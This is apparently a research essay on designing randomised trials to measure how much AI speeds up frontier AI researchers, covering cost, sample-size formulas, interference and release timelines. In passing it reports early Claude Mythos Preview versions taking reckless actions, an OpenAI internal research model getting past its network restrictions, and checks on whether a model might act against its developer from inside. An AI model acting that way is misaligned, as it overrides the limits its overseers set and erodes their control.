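If AI multiplies a researcher's output by u, a researcher who normally uses AI loses 1 − 1/u of her usual output when she has to work without it during the trial. At u = 2 she loses half, so 20 control researchers over four weeks (80 researcher-weeks) would lose 40 researcher-weeks of their usual output.

| Uplift (u) | Share of usual output lost | Weeks lost out of 80 | Value at $2 million a year |
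|---|---|---|---|
| 7/6 | 14% | 11 | $0.4 million |
| 1.4 | 29% | 23 | $0.9 million |
| 2 | 50% | 40 | $1.5 million |
| 5 | 80% | 64 | $2.5 million |
| 10 | 90% | 72 | $2.8 million |

A larger uplift means the control arm loses more work, so a trial sacrifices the most work when its result matters most. But the loss levels off, because 20 people can't lose more than the 80 weeks they work in total. A large uplift is also easier to detect, which might allow a smaller control arm.

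The dollar figures are probably too low, because a company expects its researchers' work to be worth more than their pay, and one late result can delay a whole team.

Nobody knows u for frontier researchers, which is why a trial is needed. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2, which would put the loss between 23 and 40 weeks. If the Anthropic employees who reported working 12 times faster were right, and their output had risen as much as their speed, the loss would be 73 weeks.

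The formula also assumes that a researcher without AI can go back to working as she did before, which may no longer be possible. OpenAI found that its research staff's median use of Codex, its coding agent, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. Several OpenAI teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments also saw attendance fall during 2026, and one stopped holding them. A control researcher could therefore get stuck on a problem that a colleague would have helped her solve a year earlier. The company could bring the office hours back for the trial, but that would take up more of its researchers' time.

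The loss is much smaller if the control arm keeps the previous model. In the earlier example, where each new model made Ana's work 7/6 times as fast, it is only 11 weeks. If the trial takes place before broad internal deployment, the control researchers lose nothing they already have and only wait four weeks longer for the new model. But a trial against the previous model answers a narrower question.

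Even the 40-week loss is small for a large company, since it is less than 0.1% of the roughly 52,000 weeks that a thousand researchers work in a year. Money alone is therefore a weak reason not to run a trial. But the loss falls on particular projects, and a manager whose four-week experiment now takes eight has good reason to object. The loss also recurs with each new trial. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that researchers would have to recruit a new group of participants to repeat an uplift study on another model, whereas they could simply rerun a benchmark.

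### Secrecy and shares

A developer's own employees are the easiest people to include in a trial, but also the least independent. An outsider would need access to an unreleased model, and probably to unpublished research methods and internal code as well. In August 2026, when Astra was still unreleased, an outsider would also have had to work inside OpenAI's high-security research environments to use it. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a contract can guarantee outside experimenters the right to publish, but whether they can get such a contract may depend on how much they need the developer.

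Employees have a financial stake in the trial's result because much of their pay is in shares. It isn't obvious which way this would bias them. A large uplift might impress investors, but it might also bring the model closer to a safety threshold that requires expensive safeguards or a halt. Safety concerns can also affect shareholders directly. Ingham reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not list on the stock market in 2026 because of safety concerns.

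A stake in the result matters more when participants can influence it, as they can here. They know whether they have the AI, so they may try harder in one arm than in the other, perhaps without meaning to. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that hiding the treatment from participants is often infeasible, but suggested that the people judging the results need not know which arm the work came from. That guards against biased marking, but not against a control researcher working half-heartedly for four weeks because she wants her AI tools back.

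### Could other people stand in?

Outsiders would avoid some of these conflicts, and several groups know a good deal about machine learning, but they lack insiders' working relationships and experience, which are harder to replace. Research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and established teams, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Outsiders also lack years of practice on the company's code and a feel for what happens when an experiment moves from one chip to thousands.

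METR had to recruit 61 machine-learning experts to collect 71 eight-hour attempts at RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks it published in 2024 and used to compare AI systems with people. Those attempts add up to 71 working days, whereas the trial of 40 researchers over four weeks would need 800. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that RE-Bench's experts could use AI tools, so their attempts don't provide a control arm without AI.

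Paying a participant for a day doesn't guarantee a usable result either. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) combines RE-Bench with HCAST, another set of tasks that METR gave to human professionals. Most participants had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and on average they had about five years of relevant experience. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts.

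Former frontier staff are the closest match, and TasteVal shows that some will take part for longer than a day. For that study, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert worked on a research problem related to their own experience, for a median of 67 hours and at an average of $119 an hour. Each attempt cost $9,123 on average, or about $219,000 for all 24. Chip rental made up at most $100 of each attempt, because the budget was 40 hours on a single H100.

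These experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so people of this calibre will sometimes agree to do that work without it. But an AI agent wrote and ran all their code, so TasteVal had no AI-free arm. It removed AI only from the part of the job where OpenAI's researchers seem to use it least, since high-level planning is still a tiny fraction of what their agents produce. The eight tasks had only three experts each on average, and the experts' scores varied widely.

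Former staff's experience also goes out of date, as the 56-fold rise in agent use within seven months suggests. Some may not be free to help. According to Fortune, Google DeepMind enforces non-compete clauses that keep some researchers from joining rivals for six to 12 months. A rival developer would struggle to recruit them for a trial during that time, though an independent evaluator might be able to, depending on the contract.

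Contractors are more plentiful, but finding good ones takes work. Schons and colleagues searched 403 consultancies with about 3.27 million employees in total and estimated that 1,121 of those employees could do technical machine-learning research, with an 80% interval of 252 to 3,165. They also approached 97 companies about a paid project. Twenty applied, eight did a three-day trial task, and five of those earned at least a conditional recommendation. Prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour.

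Three of the eight scored above 90%, so some contractors can do difficult work. But even the very capable firms preferred to have someone else, a "vision holder", set the research direction. A trial with contractors could therefore measure how much AI speeds up experiments that others have chosen. It would provide little evidence on whether AI helps people choose better experiments, which might be where much of the gain in value comes from.

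Doctoral students and academics do choose their own questions, and they cost far less than $960 an hour. But a trial with students could overstate the uplift for frontier researchers, because earlier trials tended to find larger gains for less experienced workers. It could also understate the uplift, because few students can spend $600 a day on AI agents, and people who have had little practice with a tool get less out of it. The only interviewee from an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use AI. Training could give students more practice with AI, but they would still lack a frontier company's code, chips and colleagues.

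Practitioners in other fields often make this kind of compromise. One told Paskov and colleagues about a study of AI in legal work that recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Others preferred hand-picked groups, which vary less and drop out less often, even though they are smaller or less typical of the people the study is about. Paskov and colleagues accept that experimenters often have to trade representativeness for feasibility, but worry that readers will extrapolate too confidently if a study does not make the trade clear. For AI research, this danger is greatest when the result is reassuring. A small uplift among doctoral students could lead a developer to conclude that its own researchers, who have far more chips and practice, gain just as little.

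## How many researchers would a clear result need?

The 40-researcher trial priced above was only an illustration, and 40 could well be too few. The number needed depends on how large AI's effect is and how much research results vary for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Why research results vary so much

Some projects take much longer than others. Ana's experiment takes ten days without AI, but a colleague's might take three days, or two months if the data turn out to be broken. With that much variation, a twofold speed-up in a handful of projects is hard to distinguish from chance.

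Many projects also fail. Becker and colleagues report that programmers in METR's first trial deliberately dropped 24 tasks, even though the tasks were short and the programmers had chosen their own. They dropped 11 because the task proved too hard and five because it was no longer relevant. Research projects that last weeks surely fail more often, although frontier companies don't appear to publish their failure rates.

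It is hard to say when a failed project is finished. If AI helps Ana discover in two days that her cleaning method doesn't work, she has gained a lot, so experimenters should count a project as finished once it has a reliable answer, even a disappointing one. Projects that researchers abandon without an answer have no completion time, and leaving them out biases the comparison if AI changes which projects people give up on.

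The value of a result may also take months to show. A method that improves a small model may do nothing for a large one, and the company may not find out until it trains its next model. Value probably also varies greatly between projects. If one project in 50 led to a major improvement, a trial with 33 projects in each arm would produce fewer than one major improvement per arm on average, so luck would largely decide which arm looked more valuable.

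### What could a trial measure?

Completion time is the easiest outcome to define. It works best when people list their tasks before randomisation, as METR's programmers did. Even then, AI can change the work people do on each task. Becker and colleagues found that programmers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.16). One programmer suggested that without AI he would have put less effort into getting his Python tooling right. Completion time doesn't capture such extra work, or the choice of project, which Ana makes before timing starts.

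Expert grades can capture quality and, to some extent, importance. Researchers who don't know which arm a project came from could score what each participant had achieved after four weeks. Kelly and colleagues recommend removing identifying details, shuffling the order and checking that graders agree. They give 0.70 as an example of a minimum agreement score, where 1 is perfect. At 0.70, about 30% of the variation in grades comes from the graders rather than the projects, so the trial needs about 43% more participants (1/0.70) than it would with perfect agreement. Averaging the grades of two independent graders would reduce the number of extra participants needed to about 21%, but would double the grading work.

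AI can also raise grades through fluency or length without improving the research. And a project that scores 8 doesn't necessarily represent a third more research than one that scores 6, so a company can't convert a difference in grades into a researcher uplift and compare it with a threshold.

Benchmark gain per unit of computing power comes closer to researcher uplift, which is measured with computing power held fixed. The experimenters could give every participant the same chips and small model, and measure how far each person raises the model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. If Ana raises an arithmetic score by six points with 64 chips over three days, her gain is six points for 192 chip-days. But raising a score from 90% to 96% may be much harder than raising it from 60% to 66%, and a gain on the small model may disappear in a larger one. People may also tune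 the model to the benchmark. The measure leaves out research that has no score to raise, such as building tools or finding a better question.

Papers are a poor outcome measure for a company that keeps its best methods secret. They also appear late, and a simple count treats a minor paper and a breakthrough alike. AI may make papers easier to write without improving the research, which might explain why the social scientists posted more working papers but did not submit noticeably more to journals.

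Counts of code changes have much the same flaw, and Epoch AI has tried to correct it by giving larger changes more weight. It asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes to the public code of OpenAI's Codex. But this method measures effort rather than value, so a useless feature counts for a lot if it is laborious to build. It also depends on how well AI models judge the time people take.

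None of these outcomes is good enough alone, so experimenters will be tempted to measure them all and emphasise the most striking result. If AI had no effect, a trial with four unrelated outcomes would still have about a 19% chance of at least one looking significant at the usual 5% level. Kelly and colleagues therefore ask experimenters to name one main outcome in advance. For a trial of research projects, completion time seems the most workable choice, with blind grades to check that faster work isn't worse.

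### The calculation

Times are easier to analyse as logarithms because AI's effect is more likely to be proportional than fixed. If AI halves the time a project takes, it saves one day on a two-day project and 20 days on a 40-day one. In both cases the natural logarithm of the time falls by ln 2, or 0.69.

The number of researchers needed in each arm, if each does one project, is then:

n = 2 s² (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

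The speed-up is r, so r = 2 means that AI halves the time. The standard deviation of the logarithms of completion times, s, measures how much those times vary within an arm. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when AI has no effect. The 0.84 sets the statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, at 80%. The 2 accounts for variation in both arms.

We assume for now that s = 1, which means that about two-thirds of projects take between 0.37 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. If a typical project takes four weeks, that range is a week and a half to 11 weeks. For r = 2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.48, or about 33 researchers per arm. The table is based on four weeks per project. Its last column shows the output lost by a control arm that has to give up AI, calculated with the earlier formula, 1 − 1/u, on the assumption that output rises as much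 as speed.

| Speed-up (r) | Researchers per arm | Researcher-weeks, both arms | Weeks of output the control arm loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33 | 264 | 66 |
| 1.5 | 96 | 768 | 128 |
| 1.2 | 472 | 3,776 | 315 |

The numbers rise steeply as the speed-up shrinks because ln r is squared. A large company could run a trial that can detect a doubling, but one that can detect a speed-up of 1.2 needs 944 researchers, which may be more than the company has. The earlier trial of 40 researchers, 20 per arm, would have only about a 59% chance of detecting a doubling.

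The earlier point that the control arm sacrifices most when AI is most useful holds for a trial of fixed size. The last column shows that if the company could match the trial's size to the effect, a large effect would require the smallest sacrifice to detect, because so few people would have to work without AI. But the company doesn't know the effect in advance. Without better information, Kelly and colleagues advise planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. With s = 1, that is a speed-up of about 1.35 to 1.5, so 96 researchers per arm is a more prudent plan than 33.

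Detecting an effect also takes far fewer researchers than measuring it precisely. If a trial with 33 researchers per arm estimated that AI doubles their speed, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.2 to 3.2 times. That is good evidence that AI helps, but a company whose researchers work 1.2 times as fast is in a very different position from one whose researchers work 3.2 times as fast. The trial would need about 232 researchers per arm to measure the speed-up to within a factor of 1.2 either way.

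The number of researchers also depends on which mistake the company wants to guard against. Kelly and colleagues want a stricter limit on false alarms for new claims about AI, 0.5% instead of 5%, because early studies set precedents. Under that limit, at 80% power, detecting a doubling takes 56 researchers per arm instead of 33. In a safety trial, though, missing a real speed-up is the more dangerous mistake, and at 80% power it happens one time in five. Cutting that risk to 5%, while keeping the usual limit on false alarms, takes 55 per arm. A company that wants both protections needs even more researchers.

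### Is s = 1 realistic?

The value of s is an assumption, and the number of researchers needed is proportional to its square. As a rough check, the published interval of 2% to 39% from METR's first trial, which covered 246 tasks, implies an s of about 0.62. At that value, detecting a doubling of speed would take only 13 researchers per arm, and detecting a speed-up of 1.2 times would take 182 per arm.

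But 0.62 is the variation left over after Becker and colleagues adjusted for the programmers' own forecasts, which had a correlation of about 0.6 with actual times. If the correlation is the same for the logarithms, the forecasts removed roughly 36% of the variance, and s would have been nearer 0.8 without them. Asking researchers to forecast each project before the coin toss would therefore be an easy way to shrink a trial if they could forecast weeks of research as well as programmers forecast two hours of coding, but it seems doubtful that they can.

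METR's second trial suggests a larger s, even though METR again collected forecasts. The intervals it reports for roughly 800 tasks imply an s of about 0.8 if its two groups of programmers varied equally and half of the tasks in each group allowed AI. The newer programmers came from a wider range of projects, which may explain the difference. Research projects are longer and less predictable than these tasks, so s = 1 looks reasonable and may be too low. At s = 1.5, detecting a doubling would take 74 researchers per arm.

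Companies would also want to know where AI helps most, but Kelly and colleagues estimate that testing for differences in its effect takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated that AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where programmers had forecast that it would save at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. TFD chose that dividing line partly because it produced larger differences, and gave no measure of uncertainty. With 800 tasks and an s of 0.8, the standard error of the gap would be about 11 percentage points even if the tasks split evenly, which is larger than the estimated gap of seven points.

 

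A bigger trial can't remove every kind of uncertainty. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of the first trial, points out that effects also vary between trials because the people, tasks and conditions differ. A single trial can't show how much they vary, so the reanalysis uses figures from collections of medical and economic trials. In the medical collection, the typical standard deviation between trials was about 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. With that much variation, even an infinitely large trial would leave the average effect across settings uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Medicine may be a poor guide to AI, and a company that only wants to know about its own staff this month doesn't need an average across settings. But this uncertainty matters if the company applies the result to another speciality or to next year's projects.

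### Two projects per person

In a crossover design, each participant works under both conditions, in random order. Ana might do one project with AI and another without. If she is a fast researcher, she is fast in both, so her speed cancels out when the experimenters compare the two.

The number of people needed in total is:

N = 2 s² (1 − b) (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

Here b is the share of the variance that comes from differences between people rather than differences between one person's projects. With s = 1, r = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the trial needs 192 researchers if each does one project, but only 48 if each does two. If each project takes four weeks, the total work falls from 768 researcher-weeks to 384.

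METR's data suggest that b = 0.5 is too generous. Becker and colleagues found that differences between programmers explained very little once they had adjusted for forecasts, although Reinhart (2025), in *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a guide to the public data for statistics students, notes that one might expect programmers to differ in experience and in the kind of tasks they set themselves. A slow programmer presumably forecasts longer times, so the forecasts already account for much of the difference. A company that collects good forecasts therefore can't count the same saving again by using a crossover.

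If b is close to zero, the trial needs 96 people doing two projects each. That is as much work in total as 192 people doing one project each, but it needs half as many people, which matters when a speciality has only 100. But each person takes part for twice as long, and what they do in one period may carry over into the next.

METR took the same idea further by giving each programmer many short tasks. It has since considered assigning each person to work either always or never with AI, which would make it harder for participants to hold back particular tasks, but it expects that design to have less statistical power and to make more people refuse to join. Short tasks require much less researcher time. With s = 0.62, detecting a speed-up of 1.2 takes about 364 tasks, and at two hours each that is 18 researcher-weeks, compared with 3,776 for four-week projects at s = 1. But such a trial measures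 only how fast people do two-hour tasks, so it misses much of what makes research valuable, such as dropping a bad idea in the second week.

### When colleagues affect each other

The calculations so far assume that one researcher's AI doesn't affect anyone else's results. Statisticians call such effects interference, and they are likely inside a company because colleagues share code, advice and chips.

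Sharing work between the two arms usually makes AI look less useful than it is. Ana's experiment takes ten days without AI and six with it, a speed-up of about 1.7. Suppose a colleague in the AI arm uses AI to write a script that saves the control arm two days. The comparison is now eight days to six, so the measured speed-up falls to about 1.3, even though AI has helped both arms.

Competition for chips can have the opposite effect. Suppose experiments take ten days before anyone has AI. When half of the researchers get it, they start so many training runs that everyone waits an extra day. Experiments then take seven days with AI and 11 without, a measured speed-up of about 1.6. If the company then gives everyone AI and the wait grows to two days, experiments take eight days, so the company's real speed-up is only 1.25. Giving each researcher a fixed chip allowance would prevent this and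 match the definition of researcher uplift, but the result would then provide little evidence about what happens when researchers compete for chips.

People in the control arm may also use the AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected more cheating than in drug trials, where patients in the control group usually can't get the drug. If a fifth of control projects secretly used AI and gained as much from it as the AI arm, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth on a log scale, and the trial would need 56% more people. Interviewees suggested monitoring use, blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops and offering an amnesty afterwards to participants who admit breaking the rules. A developer can log every use of its own models, but it can't as easily stop people in different arms from talking to each other.

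Kelly and colleagues advise experimenters to randomise at the level where people influence each other. A research company could do this by giving AI to some whole teams and not others. Teammates could then share freely, and the trial would measure team uplift, the gain in what a group achieves together. But teams would still influence each other by sharing the company's code and competing for its chips.

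It also costs a lot of statistical power, because teammates' results resemble each other. They have the same manager, the same codebase and often the same bad luck. With teams of m people and a within-team correlation of c, the sample has to grow by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) c

For teams of eight and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates' results, the number of researchers needed grows by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.2, or 2.4. Detecting a doubling in speed would then take about 160 researchers, in 20 teams, instead of 66, and the trial would take 640 researcher-weeks instead of 264. Detecting a 1.5-times speed-up would take about 58 teams, compared with the two in Project Fetch.

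The correlation of 0.2 is another assumption, since there seems to be no published figure for AI research teams. At 0.05, 12 teams would be enough to detect a doubling, and at 0.5 the trial would need 38. Making the teams larger helps little, because at a correlation of 0.2 even an enormous team provides no more information than five researchers from different teams. The company has to find more teams instead.

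### A new model against the last one

The difference between a new model and its predecessor matters most directly for a release decision, but it is also the hardest effect to detect. The control arm already has a good AI system, so the remaining gain is probably small. In the earlier example, each new model made Ana's work 7/6 times as fast. With s = 1, detecting that gain takes 660 researchers per arm, or 5,280 researcher-weeks. Even with METR's lower figure for s, it takes 254 per arm.

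Interference is also harder to prevent when both arms use similar tools and exchange AI-written code. Each release needs its own trial with its own participants, which is one reason Paskov and colleagues think direct comparisons between model versions are often infeasible. One advantage of the comparison is that the company could hide which model each person is using, since everyone has some AI, although researchers who spend all day with these models might soon guess.

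Suppose a company runs the 66-person trial, designed to detect a doubling of researchers' speed, at each of five releases, and each release makes researchers 7/6 times as fast as before. Each trial has only about a one-in-ten chance of detecting a speed-up that small. There is about a 60% chance that none of the five trials gives a significant result, even though the five models together have more than doubled researchers' speed. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that this kind of gradual change is a "boiling frog" problem.

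Comparing the fifth model directly with the one that preceded all five would work far better. A trial with the same 66 people would have about an 88% chance of detecting the combined effect. But the company would have to keep the old model running and persuade 33 researchers to go back to it, and the result would come too late to inform the first four releases.

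## Can a trial of weeks-long research finish before release?

The calculations above allowed four weeks for a research project, which may be more time than a developer has. Writing for METR, an organiser of an eight-week uplift trial in biology estimates that companies typically have "days or few weeks" between the end of training and planned deployment.

### How long developers wait

Developers rarely publish the dates needed to check this, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version from 24 February 2026. Six weeks later, on 7 April, the company announced that it would give the model to a few outside partners but not to the general public. A four-week trial starting on the first day of internal use would have ended on 24 March, leaving two weeks to judge the results. A crossover trial with two four-week projects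 per person would have ended on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement.

Anthropic changed how it trained the model several times after staff began using it, partly because early versions had taken reckless actions. A trial that began when staff first used the model would therefore have tested a different version from the one the partners received, and waiting for the final version would have left less than six weeks.

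Less is known about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published when its staff first used the model, though it was already restricting their use in August. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass tests and then go through a period of restricted use before staff could use them widely as coding agents. An unofficial timeline, *GPT 6*, estimates that the long first stage of training ended around July and that later training resumed on 28 August after a two-week pause. That later training may have been for a successor, but if it was for Astra, the final model was less than a week old at release.

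Release dates also move. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to allow more time for safety work and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 75 days after the release of the first Astra, so an eight-week trial that started on the day of the first release would have ended 19 days before GPT-6.2 came out.

Some projects will miss whatever deadline the trial sets, and dropping them distorts the comparison. Suppose a typical project takes four weeks without AI and two with it, and completion times vary as much as before (s = 1). After six weeks, about 34% of the control projects would still be unfinished, compared with 14% of the AI projects. Comparing only finished projects would remove more slow projects from the control arm, and a true doubling of speed would look like a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Statisticians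 can avoid most of this error by recording that an unfinished project took "at least six weeks". But an unfinished project provides less information than a finished one, so the trial would need more projects.

### Eight weeks in a biology laboratory

The best-documented example of the mismatch comes from Active Site, a research nonprofit that wanted to know whether AI helps novices with the laboratory skills involved in making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

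Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, the participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions beyond the goal of each task, so they had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which arm a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a relatively safe virus. Four of the 77 people with AI managed this (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Active Site points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants could change the result. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI had no effect. On the cell task alone, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and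 colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates on the main outcome, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Because the tasks proved so hard, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. They suggest that future experimenters run larger pilot studies or give participants more time. Either change would make a trial more reliable but less likely to finish before a release.

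The trial spent eight weeks in the laboratory, but according to the organiser, four people worked on it for more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Six days later, Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

The organiser thinks a shortage of skilled people is a bigger barrier to running more such trials than money, especially a shortage of the operations staff who turn a design into a working trial. Benchmarks can cost as much as a trial, and the organiser puts two leading biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. The organiser expects trials with teams of experts to be substantially harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define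 when the research is new.

An AI company would avoid some of these difficulties because it already employs the participants and doesn't need a biology laboratory. It can also collect project plans, choose judges and write the analysis code before the model exists, so only the research and the judging have to fit between training and release. But that requires a team that stays ready from one release to the next, and preparing early doesn't shorten a four-week project.

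### When the model changes during the trial

Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Participants in the AI arm received OpenAI's GPT-5 for the last 12 of the 39 sessions and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to that summer's leading models, and the result can't be attributed to any one of them.

At least everyone in the AI arm got the new models on the same day. Paskov and colleagues explain that the comparison between the arms can stay fair after a change of this kind, but may not if some participants get a different version from others. An update is especially awkward in a crossover trial, where half of the participants use AI in the first period and the other half in the second. Suppose Ana's ten-day experiment takes seven days with the old version and six with the new one. If the developer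 updates the model between the two periods, a trial of such experiments would estimate a saving of 3.5 days, although the old version saves three days and the new one saves four.

Experimenters may not know that a model has changed. Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who had planned a study around a public model that could run code and install software. The model then began refusing more requests, and the interviewee's team could no longer get the earlier version.

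New restrictions on a model could ruin an outsider's trial of AI research. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's help with developing frontier models. According to a forum post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had planned to weaken some answers without telling the user, but dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strong backlash. Requests that triggered the restriction then went openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Participants in a trial that began on launch day might have spent two days with a deliberately weakened model and the rest with an old one. On 12 June, days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, according to a notice on its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic later restored access.

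The developer could prevent many of these problems by keeping one copy of the model unchanged throughout the trial, together with its instructions, tools and safety filters, since a change to any of them can affect what participants achieve. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee this to outside experimenters, if necessary through a secure research environment. A company that tests its own model doesn't need such a guarantee because it controls the version itself.

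But a fixed version can still become unavailable. OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after an internal research model got past its network restrictions, according to unwire.hk's Hong Kong news report *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026). A similar stop during a trial would add 11 days to the AI arm's projects for a reason unrelated to the model's usefulness. The experimenters would have to subtract the lost time or pause both arms.

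A fixed version also goes out of date. TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* reports figures from Vercel, whose software connects businesses to AI models. Use of a typical model peaks within four weeks of launch, and the model has a "half-life" of about six weeks. Frontier researchers may switch even faster because they get new models before the public. An eight-week trial could therefore produce a clear result for a model that its participants would no longer choose.

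Developers can gain some time by starting the trial with an unfinished version of the model. Anthropic did this with its biology trials for Mythos Preview, because trials with people take longer than automated tests. It then used automated tests to check that the early version had similar capabilities to the final one. This approach seems reasonable for a test of biological knowledge. It is riskier for AI research, where it also matters how reliably a model works over several days, because later training may change that reliability.

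### What a one-day task leaves out

Experimenters usually meet a tight deadline by shortening the task. In one of Anthropic's trials, biologists with doctorates had 16 hours, spread over three days, to write a detailed virology protocol. The 12 people with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, and the ten with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, ten people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, but they had four days. Nobody can tell whether the extra day, the choice of people or chance explains why people appeared to do better with the older Opus model than with its successor.

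A one-day task could cover part of Ana's work, such as writing a script to clean training data. But the experimenters would have to choose the research question for her, since she could hardly choose a good one and answer it within a day. They would therefore miss any gain from AI leading her to a better question, and any harm from AI encouraging her to pursue a poor one because it was quick to test.

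These omissions matter because a clear task that takes a day or less tests very little of some of the models' known weaknesses. In Anthropic's survey of 18 staff, Mythos Preview's major weaknesses compared with a junior researcher or engineer included managing itself through ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities, and research taste (judging what is worth trying).

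A one-day task also removes most of the waiting, because it has room only for training runs that take a few hours. If waiting for the chips takes up a share w of a project, and AI makes the rest of the work r times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

1 / (w + (1 − w) / r)

For Ana's experiment, w is 0.3 and r is about 2.3 (seven days of her own work cut to three), so the overall speed-up is about 1.7. Even if AI did all of her own work instantly, the overall speed-up could not exceed 3.3. A one-day coding task would show only the fourfold speed-up in her coding. She can do other things while a model trains, so the wait may slow her down less than the formula implies, but a one-day task can't measure that either.

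Dead ends are even harder to fit into a one-day trial. Suppose Ana's cleaning method seems to work only because of a bug, and she builds on the result for a week before she finds out. AI might help her spot the bug on the first day. It might also write such a convincing analysis that she doesn't find the bug until the second week. In a one-day trial, she would hand in a promising result.

Active Site's trial shows that early progress can be misleading. In the DNA task, people with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups asked for the right materials about equally often. At 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the people with AI got through, yet they were no more likely to complete all three core tasks. Too few people finished to rule out a real benefit, but measuring only how fast people got started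 would have given a much more favourable result for AI.

Anthropic's staff also had to revise several claims, made in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up, each contribution appeared to be real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a person's idea rather than its own. The follow-up took time that judges in a one-day trial would not have.

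Tasks that suit a short trial also tend to suit AI. Outside testers asked Mythos Preview to work on an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. They estimated from a simplified version of the task that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement what the model found. But they cautioned that the task was well defined, gave fairly quick feedback and depended little on other code or earlier research. Those features would make the task convenient for a trial but also make it unlike much of the work at an AI company.

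Short tasks can also underestimate AI. If an agent's main advantage is that it can run experiments every night for two weeks, an eight-hour task won't measure that advantage. A company therefore can't estimate AI's effect on long projects by reducing a one-day result by some standard amount.

### Is release the right deadline?

Broad internal deployment is a more important deadline than public release, because AI can speed up a developer's research from the first day of internal use. That deadline also leaves far less time for a trial. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from wide internal use for only 24 hours, which is too short for a trial of weeks-long research. Anthropic used the delay to check whether the model might act against the company from inside its own systems.

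Older models can affect the research before a new one exists. OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models had a significant role in supervising training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Some models may never be released. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted whether their strongest models could be released safely. According to Exame, one option under discussion was to keep future frontier models inside the companies, though neither had announced such a decision. If a company required a trial only before release, it would never have to test a model it kept internal, even if its researchers used it every day. Anthropic says that keeping a model internal doesn't automatically make it safe, according to Business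 Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

To finish a trial before internal use, a developer would have to make its researchers wait. Anthropic's 14-day rule leaves enough time for one of Ana's ten-day experiments but not for a four-week project. Amodei has since suggested a legal waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a new model to help develop a more capable one. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) supports the idea. Sixty days would cover an eight-week trial and leave four days to judge the results.

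As with the 14-day rule, a trial would need an exception, or participants would have to do research that could not help the next model. They might work on a small model and keep their findings sealed until the wait was over. Patel would also require the company to release the model to the public for the whole waiting period. Under that rule, a trial could finish after public release but before the model helped to build its successor. However, people in the control arm could then use the model outside work.

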